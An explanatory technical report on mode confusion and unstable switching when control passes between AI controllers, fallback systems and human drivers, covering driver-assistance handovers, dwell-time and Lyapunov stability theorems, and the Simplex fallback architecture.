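# Mode confusion and unstable switching when control passes between AI, fallback systems and people

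## What a control mode is, and how switching can fail

Many machines that run on artificial intelligence have more than one way of operating, and engineers call each one a mode. A car may steer itself in slow traffic and leave the steering to its driver everywhere else. A drone may fly under a neural network and fall back on a simpler program when the network's commands become dangerous. Switching between modes can fail in two ways. The machine can switch too often or at bad moments, which is a stability problem. The people who depend on the machine can also lose track of which mode is active, which researchers call mode confusion.

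A 2023 test drive in Los Angeles shows how both can arise. Jameson Dow, who describes the drive in Electrek's *Hands-off with the first true hands-free car in the US*, sat in a Mercedes-Benz EQS in heavy traffic while the car's Drive Pilot system drove. When the car was alongside a school bus, the system warned Dow to take over because of an emergency vehicle nearby. The screen turns red during such a warning, any video stops, chimes sound and the seat belt tugs, so it is hard to miss. Dow suspected that the unlit stop signs on the side of the bus had triggered the warning, though a signal from another Mercedes was also possible. A few seconds later, Dow could switch the system back on.

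The car gave up control because of a condition that either wasn't true or lasted only a moment. This would be a nuisance if it happened once, but the tester in SlashGear's *Handing Over Control To Mercedes-Benz's Robot Chauffeur Brought Out Our Trust Issues* had it happen every couple of minutes as traffic sped up and slowed down, and had to press a sequence of buttons each time.

Even when the car times a switch well, the driver can be mistaken about which mode is on. The car with Drive Pilot also had a lesser system that steered and braked but required the driver to watch the road. Dow grew comfortable with Drive Pilot so quickly that lapses in attention seemed likely when only the lesser system was on. The SlashGear tester found that when Drive Pilot switched off, the car went back to manual driving and the lesser system stayed off until the driver reactivated it. A driver who took the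 wheel and assumed that the lesser system had taken over would be wrong.

### Modes, controllers and driving levels

A mode is a state in which a system follows one set of rules for acting and for interpreting input. Ford's BlueCruise has two modes in which the car steers and keeps its distance, and they differ mainly in how the system interprets what the driver does. Letting go of the wheel gets no response in hands-free mode, but in hands-required mode it starts a series of escalating alerts after 15 seconds, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

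Jef Raskin, the interface designer who started Apple's Macintosh project, added the user's attention to the definition of a mode. In *The Humane Interface* (2000), he calls an interface modal with respect to a gesture only if the gesture can produce different responses depending on the current state, and the user's attention is not on that state. With Caps Lock, for example, a letter key types a capital or a small letter depending on the lock, and a typist who is thinking about the sentence isn't thinking about the lock. The Shift key changes the letter keys in the same way but causes far fewer mistakes, because the typist has to hold it down. On this definition, the same car can be modal for a driver who is watching a video and not modal for one who has just read the instrument panel. An icon for the active mode therefore helps only if it appears where the driver's attention already is.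 Research on automation mostly uses "mode" more broadly, for any state with its own rules, and Raskin's condition describes when such a state is likely to cause errors.

In the designs most relevant to this report, two controllers share one machine. The AI controller, often a neural network, is the more capable one, but nobody has fully verified its behaviour. The fallback controller is simpler and trusted. It takes over when the AI controller fails, or when a monitor (software that checks the machine's state) classifies the AI controller's behaviour as unsafe. Some papers call the AI controller the "advanced" or "high-performance" controller, and the fallback the "baseline", "backup" or "high-assurance" controller. The change from the AI controller to the fallback is the forward switch, and the change back is the return switch, which much of the literature calls "reverse switching".

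SAE International, an engineering society, defines levels of driving automation. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. Older SAE wording, reprinted in *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018), is "request to intervene", and the term in UN rules is "transition demand". If nobody takes over, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. *What it's like to experience Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot automated system* (Korn, 2023) reports that after 10 seconds without a response, the car braked to a halt in its lane, turned on its hazard lights, unlocked the doors and called for help.

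Drive Pilot's conditional automation worked only in heavy traffic moving at under 40 mph, with a car ahead, in good weather and on a mapped freeway. Its permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain or fog. A change in any of these conditions could require a switch in control. *Generative AI and Attentive User Interfaces* (2024) separates predictable, "scheduled" takeover requests, such as those for a motorway exit or a known road closure, from unpredictable, "imminent" ones, such as those for a broken-down car in the lane. It notes that nobody knows how often imminent requests occur.

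A level describes what a system can do, not which mode it is in at a given moment. For this reason, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) argues that the level at which a car is operating, which rises and falls as features engage and disengage, matters more to a driver's daily safety than the fixed SAE level. In the NTSB report, for example, about ten minutes of data from one trip in a Ford show multiple changes between manual driving, adaptive cruise control (which only manages speed and distance) and BlueCruise, although it was a level 2 car throughout.

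### How switching becomes unstable

A household thermostat has the same problem in its simplest form. Suppose the room warms by 0.1 degrees a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off, and the thermostat reads the temperature once a minute. With a single threshold at 20 degrees, the heater comes on at 19.9, goes off a minute later at 20.0, and comes on again a minute after that, switching 60 times an hour. Engineers call this rapid, repeated switching between modes around a threshold "chattering".

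Suppose the thermostat instead has two thresholds, so that the heater comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21. The temperature then has to move two degrees between switches, which takes 20 minutes, so the heater switches 3 times an hour. Using different thresholds for leaving a mode and returning to it is called hysteresis. In general, if the thresholds are *w* degrees apart and the temperature moves at *r* degrees a minute, the time between switches is *w*/*r* minutes. A wider gap means fewer switches, but the room's temperature now varies by two degrees instead of staying within a tenth of a degree.

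A drone can get caught in the same loop as the heater. Suppose the monitor activates the fallback controller whenever the drone comes within two metres of a wall. The fallback backs the drone away, but once the distance passes two metres, the monitor restores the AI controller, which flies towards the wall again. Setting the return switch at three metres breaks the loop, as does a dwell time, which is a minimum time that the system must stay in a mode before it may switch again. Delaying the return switch reduces performance somewhat, but delaying the switch to the fallback is more serious because it leaves an unsafe controller in charge. Besides chattering, switching can cause instability in a machine that either controller would keep stable alone, a problem that theorems on dwell time address.

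Drive Pilot had a cruder protection. The car never switched back to automated driving by itself, and the driver had to press the buttons. This prevents control from passing back and forth automatically, but it means the driver has to reactivate the system after every brief lapse in the conditions. The periods of automated driving can also be short. In *Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023), 30 people used Drive Pilot for the first time on a German motorway. The system was active a little more than five times per person, for 3.2 minutes on average and a minimum of around 30 seconds. The test stretch was only 4 km long, which probably cut some of these periods short.

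### What people know about the active mode

Mode awareness means knowing which mode a system is in, what that mode will do and which mode it will change to. Each part can fail separately. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper prompted partly by four airline accidents, traces mode problems to people misidentifying the current mode, having difficulty understanding how it behaves or having difficulty with prediction. A driver can correctly read "BlueCruise" on the panel and still not know that accelerating past 80 mph will end hands-free mode.

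Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode and it is actually in another. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) uses the term slightly differently, for drivers who are unsure whether the car is in manual or automated mode, or which automated mode it is in. The difference matters in practice because an unsure driver has a reason to check the display, unlike one who is confident but wrong.

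A mode error is an action that suits the mode a person believes the system is in, but not the mode it is actually in. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues observed that some drivers, after using level 3, also let go of the steering wheel in level 2 until the car issued a warning. This may have been a mode error, or the drivers may have known they were in level 2 and overestimated its abilities. The researchers could not tell which from behaviour alone. The difference matters because a clearer display would help a confused driver but do little for an overconfident one.

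With automation, the error is often a failure to act. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), a road test by the American motoring association, covered five level 2 cars over 80.9 hours in Los Angeles traffic. Lane centring, adaptive cruise control or both switched off about once every 85 minutes. The two cars that allowed hands-off driving also switched off that function 126 times in 32.2 hours, while continuing to steer and brake. The testers observed that drivers can miss the icons and sounds that announce a deactivation, particularly when they are watching the road, as level 2 drivers are supposed to. A driver who misses them may keep supervising a system that has switched off instead of taking over.

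An automation surprise is an action by the automation that the user did not expect. Mode confusion is a common cause, but a failed sensor can surprise a pilot who knows which mode is active. A driver can also be wrong about the mode for many miles without being surprised, if the road is straight and nothing exposes the mistake.

### Who starts a change and who receives control

Changes of control differ in who starts them and who ends up in charge.

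| Started by | Person receives control | AI controller receives control | Fallback controller receives control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A driver brakes and takes over from the car | A driver presses the buttons that start Drive Pilot | A safety pilot switches a drone from its neural network to a simple hovering program |
| AI controller | A car nears a construction zone and issues a takeover request | A chat assistant passes a hard question to a larger model | A robot's planner finds no safe path and hands over to a program that halts the robot |
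| Monitor | A camera loses sight of the driver's eyes, which triggers a takeover request | A monitor detects that a drone is safe again and restores the neural network | A monitor calculates that a drone will hit a wall and activates the hovering program |

People have the least trouble with mode changes that they start themselves. An indirect mode change is one that the person did not command. Most changes started by an AI controller or a monitor are indirect, and so are some that result from a person's own action. For example, when a driver in hands-free BlueCruise speeds up past 80 mph, the system switches to hands-required mode, although the driver only wanted to go faster.

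Real handovers do not always fit one cell of the table. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 takeovers from level 2 driving on ordinary roads and reviewed 6,206 of them closely. In 65.6% of cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system disengaged. The driver and the automation were therefore briefly active at the same time, and the takeover began before the logged time of the switch.

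### What each kind of evidence can reach

The people who study unstable switching are mostly control engineers, while those who study mode confusion are mostly psychologists and human factors researchers. The two groups' methods miss different problems.

A theorem can guarantee that a system will not chatter, but only if the machine behaves as the equations assume. Those equations usually don't include a person. Simulations and robot tests relax some of the assumptions but cover only the situations somebody chose to run. With a formal model of mode confusion, a computer can search every sequence of mode changes that a design permits for points where a user's assumed beliefs would be wrong. This can establish that a confusion is possible, but not how often real users would experience it.

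Accident investigations examine real people and real harm, but they rely on incomplete records. In one of the two crashes in the NTSB report, in San Antonio in February 2024, the car's BlueCruise module stored nothing about the crash, and the data the car had sent to Ford stopped about five and a half minutes before it. Investigators also have no records of the many drivers who were confused but did not crash. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a habit of blaming the people closest to a failure, after which the search for causes tends to stop early. If an inquiry stops once it finds that the driver was inattentive, investigators will learn little about the design of the modes.

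In experiments, researchers can ask people which mode they believe is active and compare two displays under the same conditions. But Wang and Zhou point out that risks and system behaviour in a simulator differ from those on the road, and that controlled studies usually measure from an explicit takeover request, which many real level 2 takeovers lack. Field data avoid both problems, but Wang and Zhou had to clean theirs before they could count takeovers. They required minimum times on and off, bridged gaps of less than a second and filtered out repeated transitions, which they treat as artefacts. This is sensible for studying how drivers brake, but it may discard the events that a study of chattering needs.

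Vehicle logs record pedal positions but not what drivers believe, so field researchers also use surveys, in which people can report only the confusion they noticed. Deployed chat assistants and software agents offer far more switches to study than cars do, although a wrong belief about which model is answering rarely has consequences within seconds. Regulations specify who must do what at a handover, but the other kinds of evidence are needed to find out whether people manage to do it.

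## What theorems say about stable switching

Control engineers call a controller stable if it brings the machine back to its target state after a disturbance. Switching between two stable controllers can send the machine out of control, even though both steer it towards the same target. The theorems on switching describe what else is needed for stability, usually a limit on when or how often the switches happen.

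### Two stable controllers that fail together

The standard counterexample comes from the control theorist Michael Branicky. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* follows the spirit of an example in his 1998 paper when it builds a similar one, and the course slides in TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* give the numbers used here. Let *x* and *y* measure how far the machine is from its target, so that both are zero when it is on target. Under the first controller they change as follows:

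d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 10*y*, d*y*/d*t* = −100*x* − *y*

Under the second controller, the 10 and the 100 trade places:

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 100*y*, d*y*/d*t* = −10*x* − *y*

In matrix form, with a semicolon between rows, these are A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1]. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. Under either controller alone, the imaginary part makes the state circle the target once every 0.199 seconds, and the negative real part makes the circles shrink, so the state ends each full turn at 82% of its starting distance from the target.

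The circles are really ellipses. The first controller's ellipse is about 3.2 times as tall as it is wide, and the second's is the same shape turned on its side. A state that starts on the *x* axis under the first controller therefore moves outwards for a quarter turn and comes back in during the next one. If a monitor activates the first controller whenever *x* and *y* have opposite signs, and the second whenever they have the same sign, each controller is active only while the state is moving outwards, and loses control just before it would have brought the state back.

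| Time (seconds) | State (*x*, *y*) | Controller that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | First |
| 0.05 | (0, −3.0) | Second |
| 0.10 | (−9.1, 0) | First |
| 0.15 | (0, 27) | Second |
| 0.20 | (82, 0) | First |

Each quarter turn multiplies the distance by √10 × e^(−0.0497), or 3.01, so a full turn multiplies it by 82. After five turns, which take just under a second, the state is 3.7 billion times as far from the target as it was at the start.

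The destabilizing rule does harm because it ties the switches to the state in the worst possible way, not because it switches too often. If the monitor swaps the two controllers, so that each is active only on its inward quarter, a full turn leaves less than 1% of the original distance, much better than either controller achieves alone. Switching by the clock every 10 milliseconds, regardless of the state, is also harmless, although it produces five times as many switches as the destabilizing rule.

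Testing each controller on its own would not reveal this instability, and checking only switching schedules that repeat cannot rule it out. As its title states, *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) concerns systems that are stable under periodic switching but not under every other kind.

### Measuring stored energy

To prove that a system is stable, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the system's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the system runs. The idea is modeled on stored energy. A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, and we can know this without calculating its path.

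For the first controller, V₁ = 10*x*² + *y*² works as an energy function. Its derivative is d*V₁*/d*t* = −2*V₁*, so this "energy" decays exponentially while the first controller is running. V₂ = *x*² + 10*y*² decays in the same way under the second controller. But the two functions can give different energies for the same state. At the point (1, 0), V₁ is 10 and V₂ is 1. The second controller can raise V₁ while lowering V₂, so V₁ may be far higher when the first controller regains control than when it lost it.

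Switching can't cause this instability if both controllers lower the same function, called a common Lyapunov function. The function's value falls whichever controller is active, so a monitor may switch at any time and any number of times. TU Delft also gives the converse, that if a system is stable under every possible switching pattern, it has a common Lyapunov function. Branicky's two controllers therefore don't have one.

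A common function can be hard to find. Engineers mostly search among quadratic functions, such as V₁ and V₂, because a computer can do this by solving a set of matrix inequalities. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, state that a common quadratic function always exists if each controller is stable and the controllers' matrices commute, meaning that A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. They also warn that the standard solvers may become ineffective as the number of controllers grows. A failed search does not show that switching is unstable, since TU Delft gives a pair of controllers that are stable under any switching but have no common quadratic function. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, survey results showing that the general problem is computationally hard and in some forms undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it in every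 case.

When the controllers have no common Lyapunov function, each can have its own. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced this method of multiple Lyapunov functions. Whenever a controller regains control, its function must be lower than when that controller last lost control, but the function can take any value in between. If every controller meets this condition at every switch, a machine that starts close enough to its target stays close to it. TU Delft's version also guarantees that the machine reaches the target, because it requires each controller's function to fall by a definite amount from one activation to the next.

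The counterexample fails this test immediately. V₁ is 9.1 when the first controller is switched out at (0, −3.0) and 820 when it is switched back in at (−9.1, 0). A monitor that enforced Branicky's condition would block that switch. Keeping the second controller active for another quarter turn, which takes only 0.05 seconds, would bring the state to (0, 2.7), where V₁ is 7.4 and the first controller could safely return. But the monitor has to measure the whole state and have both functions available.

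### Switching slowly enough

A simpler protection is to limit how often the system switches. Lin and Antsaklis explain the instability as a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switches add. If each controller stays active long enough to remove this energy before the next switch, the system settles. For any finite set of stable linear controllers, some minimum time between switches, called a dwell time, guarantees this.

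A fixed dwell time is stricter than it needs to be, because two switches in quick succession do no lasting harm if a long quiet period follows. In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, replaced the minimum gap with an average. They require that in any period of length *t*, the number of switches *N* satisfies

*N* ≤ *N₀* + *t*/*T*

Here *T* is the average dwell time, and *N₀*, the chatter bound, allows for bursts of switching. For example, with *T* = 10 seconds and *N₀* = 3, a system may switch at most nine times in any minute, and three of those switches may come almost at once.

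How large *T* has to be depends on two numbers. Suppose that each controller's Lyapunov function falls at least as fast as e^(−2λ*t*) while that controller is active. Suppose also that, at any given state, one controller's function is never more than μ times another's. Each switch can then multiply the energy by at most μ, and after *t* seconds and *N* switches the energy is at most

μ^*N* × e^(−2λ*t*)

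times its starting value. Replacing *N* by its limit, *N₀* + *t*/*T*, gives

μ^*N₀* × e^((ln μ/*T* − 2λ)*t*)

The first factor is a fixed number. The second shrinks towards zero if ln μ/*T* is less than 2λ, or in other words if

*T* > ln μ/(2λ)

Hespanha and Morse proved that, for stable linear controllers, there is always an average time between switches long enough to keep the system stable, whatever the chatter bound. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives the explicit formula in slightly different notation.

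For Branicky's controllers, λ is 1 because both functions shrink as e^(−2*t*), and μ is 10 because V₁ and V₂ differ by at most a factor of ten. The average gap between switches must therefore exceed ln(10)/2, which is 1.151 seconds. The formula is only slightly cautious here, even though this gap is long for a machine that makes a quarter turn in 0.05 seconds. Switching every 1.1425 seconds allows exactly 23 quarter turns between switches, so each switch comes at the worst point of the cycle and the state grows by 0.9% from one switch to the next. The shortest safe dwell time must therefore lie between 1.1425 and 1.151 seconds.

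Under the chatter bound, a system can be stable even though its distance grows a lot before it starts to shrink. The factor μ^(N₀) applies to the energy, which is a squared distance, so with μ = 10 and N₀ = 4 the distance may first grow by a factor of up to 100. This allows one complete turn of the disastrous rule, after which the machine would need about 4.4 seconds without a switch to get back to where it was.

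### When an average is weaker than a minimum

A minimum gap between switches can guarantee stability when an average gap of the same length does not, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. Della Rossa and Tanwani give an example with two controllers. The system is stable if every gap lasts at least 2.1 time units, but unstable when the gaps alternate between 1.11 and 4.71 units, even though these average 2.91. The short gap ends just after the first controller has stretched the state, and the state doesn't shrink enough during the long gap, so it grows by about 10% per cycle.

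The two researchers used a numerical search for Lyapunov functions to prove that any average above 5.47 units is safe. The true limit for this system is therefore between 2.91 and 5.47, compared with at most 2.1 for a fixed minimum. An engineer who proves that a minimum gap is safe and later relaxes it to an average, perhaps to let the system respond faster to a sudden hazard, would have to redo the proof.

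Engineers had known since 1999 that suitable Lyapunov functions guarantee stability under an average dwell time, but not whether a stable system must have such functions. Della Rossa and Tanwani's main result was a proof that it must, for a particular kind of stability. This kind requires the distance from the target to stay within a bound that grows by at most a fixed factor at each switch and shrinks as time passes, whatever the schedule. If no suitable functions exist, the system lacks this property. In practice, however, a computer can search only limited families of functions, so a failed search doesn't show that none exist.

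It is also unknown whether this property is equivalent to a more natural one, that the system is stable for each chatter bound taken separately. The researchers conjecture that it is. They showed that no single guarantee can cover all chatter bounds at once unless the system is stable under arbitrary switching. A design that limits the average switching rate also needs a limit on the size of a burst of switches.

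### Chattering and Zeno behaviour

All of this assumes that somebody controls the timing of the switches. When the state triggers them, they can come arbitrarily close together. The set of states at which a monitor changes controllers is called a switching surface, such as the line two metres from the wall in the earlier drone example. Suppose the AI controller flies the drone towards the wall at 2 metres a second, the fallback backs it away at 1 metre a second, and the monitor checks the distance 50 times a second. The AI controller carries the drone 4 cm over the line between checks, and the fallback takes two checks to bring it back. The drone hovers within a few centimetres of the line and changes controllers about 33 times a second, or more often if the monitor is faster.

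A machine that chatters this quickly behaves as if it were run by a weighted average of the two controllers, with weights equal to the share of time each is active. This average may be unstable even if both controllers are stable. Consider one controller with the matrix [−1, 10; 0, −1] and another with [−1, 0; 10, −1]. Both are stable, but their equal-weight average is [−1, 5; 5, −1], which has an eigenvalue of +4. With very fast switching and equal time for each controller, a state with *x* = *y* grows about 55-fold every second. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* therefore lists the stability of every weighted average among the necessary conditions for stability under arbitrary switching.

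In the most extreme case, a system switches infinitely many times in a finite period. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. The usual illustration is a bouncing ball, and *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) uses it as one of the simplest examples of a switched system. If the first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, then in the model infinitely many bounces take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 seconds.

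No real controller can switch infinitely often in a finite time, because its computer runs at a fixed rate. A design with this Zeno behaviour would instead switch at nearly every check on a real machine, and in a simulation the time steps would keep shrinking and never get past a certain moment. Zeno behaviour still matters for the theorems because they assume it doesn't occur. Branicky's 1993 paper assumes only finitely many switches in any finite time, and Shorten and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of a switching signal. Even "arbitrary switching" in these results excludes Zeno behaviour, so a designer has to rule it out separately, which a dwell time does by definition.

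### How hysteresis spaces out the switches

Hysteresis also guarantees a minimum time between switches, as long as there is a limit on how fast the monitored quantity can change. In the lecture *LMI/SOS Tools for the Study of Hybrid Systems*, Peet uses a thermostat to link dwell-time limits to hysteresis. The earlier thermostat calculation applies to any score a monitor uses, such as the distance to a wall or a chat assistant's estimate of how hard a question is. If the band between the two thresholds is *h* wide and the score changes by at most *L* per second, switches are at least *h*/*L* seconds apart.

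For a drone that can fly at up to 4 metres a second, thresholds at two and three metres guarantee at least 0.25 seconds between switches. If the controllers needed the 1.151 seconds of Branicky's example, the band between the thresholds would have to be more than 4.6 metres wide. In a small room, the AI controller would then almost never regain control. Sensor noise effectively narrows the band. With errors of up to 10 cm either way, a drone in the one-metre band may travel only 80 cm between switches, so the guaranteed gap falls to 0.2 seconds. If the noise is wider than the band, there is no guarantee at all.

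A fixed band works poorly when the size of the scores varies. If the monitor scores controllers by their recent errors, a band that suits errors of around 100 is far too wide for errors of around 1. Hespanha and Morse analyse a rule that compares ratios instead. Each of *m* candidate controllers has a score based on the prediction errors of its paired model, and a lower score is better. The supervisor, which chooses the controller, keeps the current one until another controller's score, multiplied by 1 + *h*, is no higher than the current one's. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the supervisor's choices, so the rule is called scale-independent hysteresis.

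The hysteresis switching theorem limits how many switches this rule can produce. The scores gradually forget old errors at a rate 2λ, but one can multiply them all by e^(2λ*t*) to cancel the forgetting. This doesn't affect any decision, and the rescaled scores never fall. A controller takes over only when its score is the lowest, and loses control only when its score is at least 1 + *h* times the lowest. Its own rescaled score must therefore grow by a factor of at least 1 + *h* every time it has a spell in control. If *m* controllers share *N* completed spells, at least one of them has had *N*/*m* or more, so its score has grown by at least (1 + *h*)^(*N*/*m*). Many switches are possible only if the scores have grown enormously. Apart from a constant, the number of switches is at most

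*m* × log(growth)/log(1 + *h*)

where "growth" compares the present rescaled score of any one candidate with the lowest score at the start.

If one candidate suits the machine, and noise and disturbances stay within limits, its rescaled score grows no faster than in proportion to e^(2λ*t*). The logarithm of this increases by 2λ a second, which gives an average dwell time of

log(1 + *h*)/(2λ*m*)

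Here λ is the rate at which old data lose weight in the scores, not the rate at which the controllers settle, and the logarithm is natural. With two controllers and λ = 0.1 per second, requiring a 50% advantage (*h* = 0.5) gives an average of 1.01 seconds between switches. Requiring the rival to be twice as good (*h* = 1) raises it to 1.73 seconds. With ten controllers instead of two, *h* = 1 guarantees an average of only 0.35 seconds. A designer can therefore slow the switching by requiring a larger advantage, discounting old data more slowly or using fewer controllers. The first two changes also make the system slower to switch away from a controller that has stopped working.

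In Hespanha and Morse's formulas, noise raises the chatter bound but, helpfully, does not change the average dwell time. Earlier proofs about hysteresis relied on showing that switching eventually stops, which rarely happens in a noisy system.

### A learning algorithm with a dwell-time filter

A system that learns which controller is best has a reason to keep trying others, which makes excessive switching more likely. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) combines a standard learning method with a dwell time. The "experts" are candidate controllers. After every step, the algorithm calculates how well each would have performed had it been in control from the start, and gives the better ones a higher probability of selection. It keeps the previous controller as often as those probabilities permit. A dwell-time filter then blocks any change until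 the current controller has been active for τ steps.

The first two parts make switches rare on average but do not prevent a harmful run of them. For the filter, Nakamura and colleagues assume that every controller, *t* steps after taking over, has reduced the initial distance to at most κρ^*t* times its size, plus an allowance for disturbances. The factor κ covers temporary growth after a switch, and ρ, which is less than 1, is the rate of decay. The state stays bounded if κρ^τ is less than 1, or equivalently if

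τ > log κ/log(1/ρ)

This is the same bargain as in the average dwell-time theorem, with κ as the cost of a switch and ρ as the recovery.

Their numerical example has κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, so the dwell time must exceed 6.6 steps, and they use 7. All four candidate controllers are stable alone, but alternating between two of them at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps. When the researchers designed a sequence of costs that encouraged switching between these two, the version without the filter had much larger states and much higher costs over 300 trials. With randomly varying costs, the unfiltered version did about as well as the filtered one, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem.

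Over a long run, the filter worsens performance only slightly. The algorithm's expected regret, meaning its extra loss compared with the best single controller chosen in hindsight, grows at most with the square root of the running time. If a run is four times as long, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound per step halves. No algorithm can achieve a better rate for the underlying learning problem, even without a dwell time.

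### Where the guarantees stop

All of these results require some knowledge of the equations of each controlled system. The values of λ and μ come from Lyapunov functions, and κ and ρ from a proof that each controller settles. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows the machine's dynamics, observes its full state and chooses only among stabilising controllers. Hespanha and Morse's supervisor can work without an exact model, but their proof requires the machine to match one of a finite list of models. A neural network that nobody has fully verified meets none of these conditions. Engineers devised the Simplex architecture for this situation, putting a trusted fallback behind an unverified controller.

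Lin and Antsaklis point out that a system with an unstable controller can fail either by staying with it too long or by returning to it too often. Suppose the energy grows as e^*t* while the AI controller is active, the fallback reduces it as e^(−2*t*), and each switch may multiply it by ten. Two seconds under the AI controller, with a switch at each end, can then raise the energy by a factor of 7.4 × 100, or about 740. The fallback needs 3.3 seconds to undo this. The right dwell time for the fallback therefore depends on how long the AI controller was active and how badly it behaved, which nobody knows in advance.

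The theorems also assume that all the controllers have the same target. The drone's AI controller flies towards a destination beyond the wall and the fallback retreats from the wall, so they share no resting point where a Lyapunov function could be zero. The band argument still gives a limit on how often this drone switches, since it needs only a limit on speed. But the formula ln μ/(2λ) doesn't apply, so showing that the drone behaves well requires another method.

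A forced dwell time can itself cause a failure. Hespanha and Morse warn that the state of a nonlinear system may escape to infinity before the supervisor is allowed to switch. For example, the solution of d*x*/d*t* = *x*² starting from *x* = 1 is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite after one second. If the machine behaves this way under the wrong controller, a dwell time of 1.151 seconds prevents the supervisor from switching in time.

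An AI controller with a fallback can avoid this danger if the dwell time applies only to the fallback. The forward switch, from the AI to the fallback, can then happen at any moment. If every spell under the fallback lasts at least *D* seconds, successive forward switches are at least *D* seconds apart, and so are successive return switches. The system can therefore switch at most 2 + 2*t*/*D* times in *t* seconds, which is an average dwell time of *D*/2 with a chatter bound of 2. With Branicky's controllers, a minimum of just over 2.3 seconds under the fallback would satisfy the theorem without delaying the switch to it.

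A proof of stability does not show that a machine will avoid obstacles on the way to its target. Branicky's first controller, running without any switching, takes a state from (1, 0) to (0, −3.0) before bringing it to the target. If there were a wall at *y* = −2, the machine would hit it, even though the controller is stable. In Nakamura and colleagues' example, with disturbances no larger than 0.2 and a start exactly on target, the formula only guarantees that the state stays within about 289 of the target. Increasing the dwell time from 7 steps to 14 would reduce this limit to about 34, so it helps to wait longer than the theorem requires. Whether 34 is acceptable depends on where the obstacles are, and a safety proof has to include them.

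## Simulation and robot tests of AI controllers with a fallback

Engineers can include obstacles in a safety proof by working out the states from which the fallback controller can still avoid them. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues designed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines, is based on this idea. In addition to the AI controller and the fallback, it has a decision module that combines the monitor with the switch. This module checks each command from the AI controller before it reaches the motors. Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the decision module. Run-time assurance is the broader term for designs that check an unverified controller while it is running.

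### The recoverable region

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a small rover whose fallback begins by braking as hard as it can. A vehicle with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.64/3.2 = 0.20 m. The researchers add a clearance of 0.20 m, plus 0.01 m for any part of an obstacle that sticks out between two sensor beams. At top speed, the fallback can therefore keep the rover safe only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At half that speed, the stopping distance is a quarter as long, so 0.26 m is enough.

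The states that meet this condition form the recoverable region. More generally, the region is the largest set of safe states that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control.

Suppose the rover is heading straight for a wall at top speed and is 0.50 m away. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, in which the rover covers 0.08 m. The AI controller's command is to keep going. The decision module simulates one step, which puts the rover 0.42 m from the wall, and allows the command. At the next check, the same command would bring the rover to 0.34 m, which is outside the region, so the decision module blocks it and activates the fallback. The rover stops 0.22 m from the wall. A decision module that checked only the present position would have allowed the second command, and the rover would have stopped at 0.14 m, inside its clearance.

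The forward switching condition is the rule that triggers the switch from the AI controller to the fallback. If the machine's response is predictable, the decision module can simulate one step ahead. Otherwise, it can calculate every state the machine might reach in one step, or engineers can shrink the region where the AI may stay in control in advance, by the furthest the state could move in that time. Shrinking the region takes almost no computation while the machine runs, but it makes the forward switch happen earlier than necessary.

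### Why returning control is harder

In the original Simplex design, the AI controller stayed off after a forward switch until a person re-enabled it. But a rover that never returns control to its AI controller may never reach its destination. To decide when to return control, the decision module needs some indication of what the AI controller will do next, and the recoverable region describes only what the fallback can do. A deterministic neural network gives the same command whenever it receives the same input, so if the network regains control where it lost it, the next check will probably trigger another forward switch.

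Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the AI controller. The first is that a simulation of the machine under the AI controller shows no switch to the fallback in the next *T* steps. The second is that the state is far enough inside the boundary. The rover uses the second condition and returns control only when its nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. That distance is the 0.41 m at which a rover at top speed switches to the fallback, plus the 0.40 m it can cover in five steps at that speed. Between 0.41 m and 0.81 m, a rover at top speed keeps whichever controller it already has, which is a form of hysteresis.

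The simulation includes the AI controller's actual behavior, so it can allow an early return when the network is about to steer away from the wall. However, it needs a good model of the machine and enough computing time. The distance rule needs neither, but it doesn't distinguish between a network that is about to turn away and one that is about to drive straight ahead. The exact values of *T* and the distance made little difference in the researchers' experiments.

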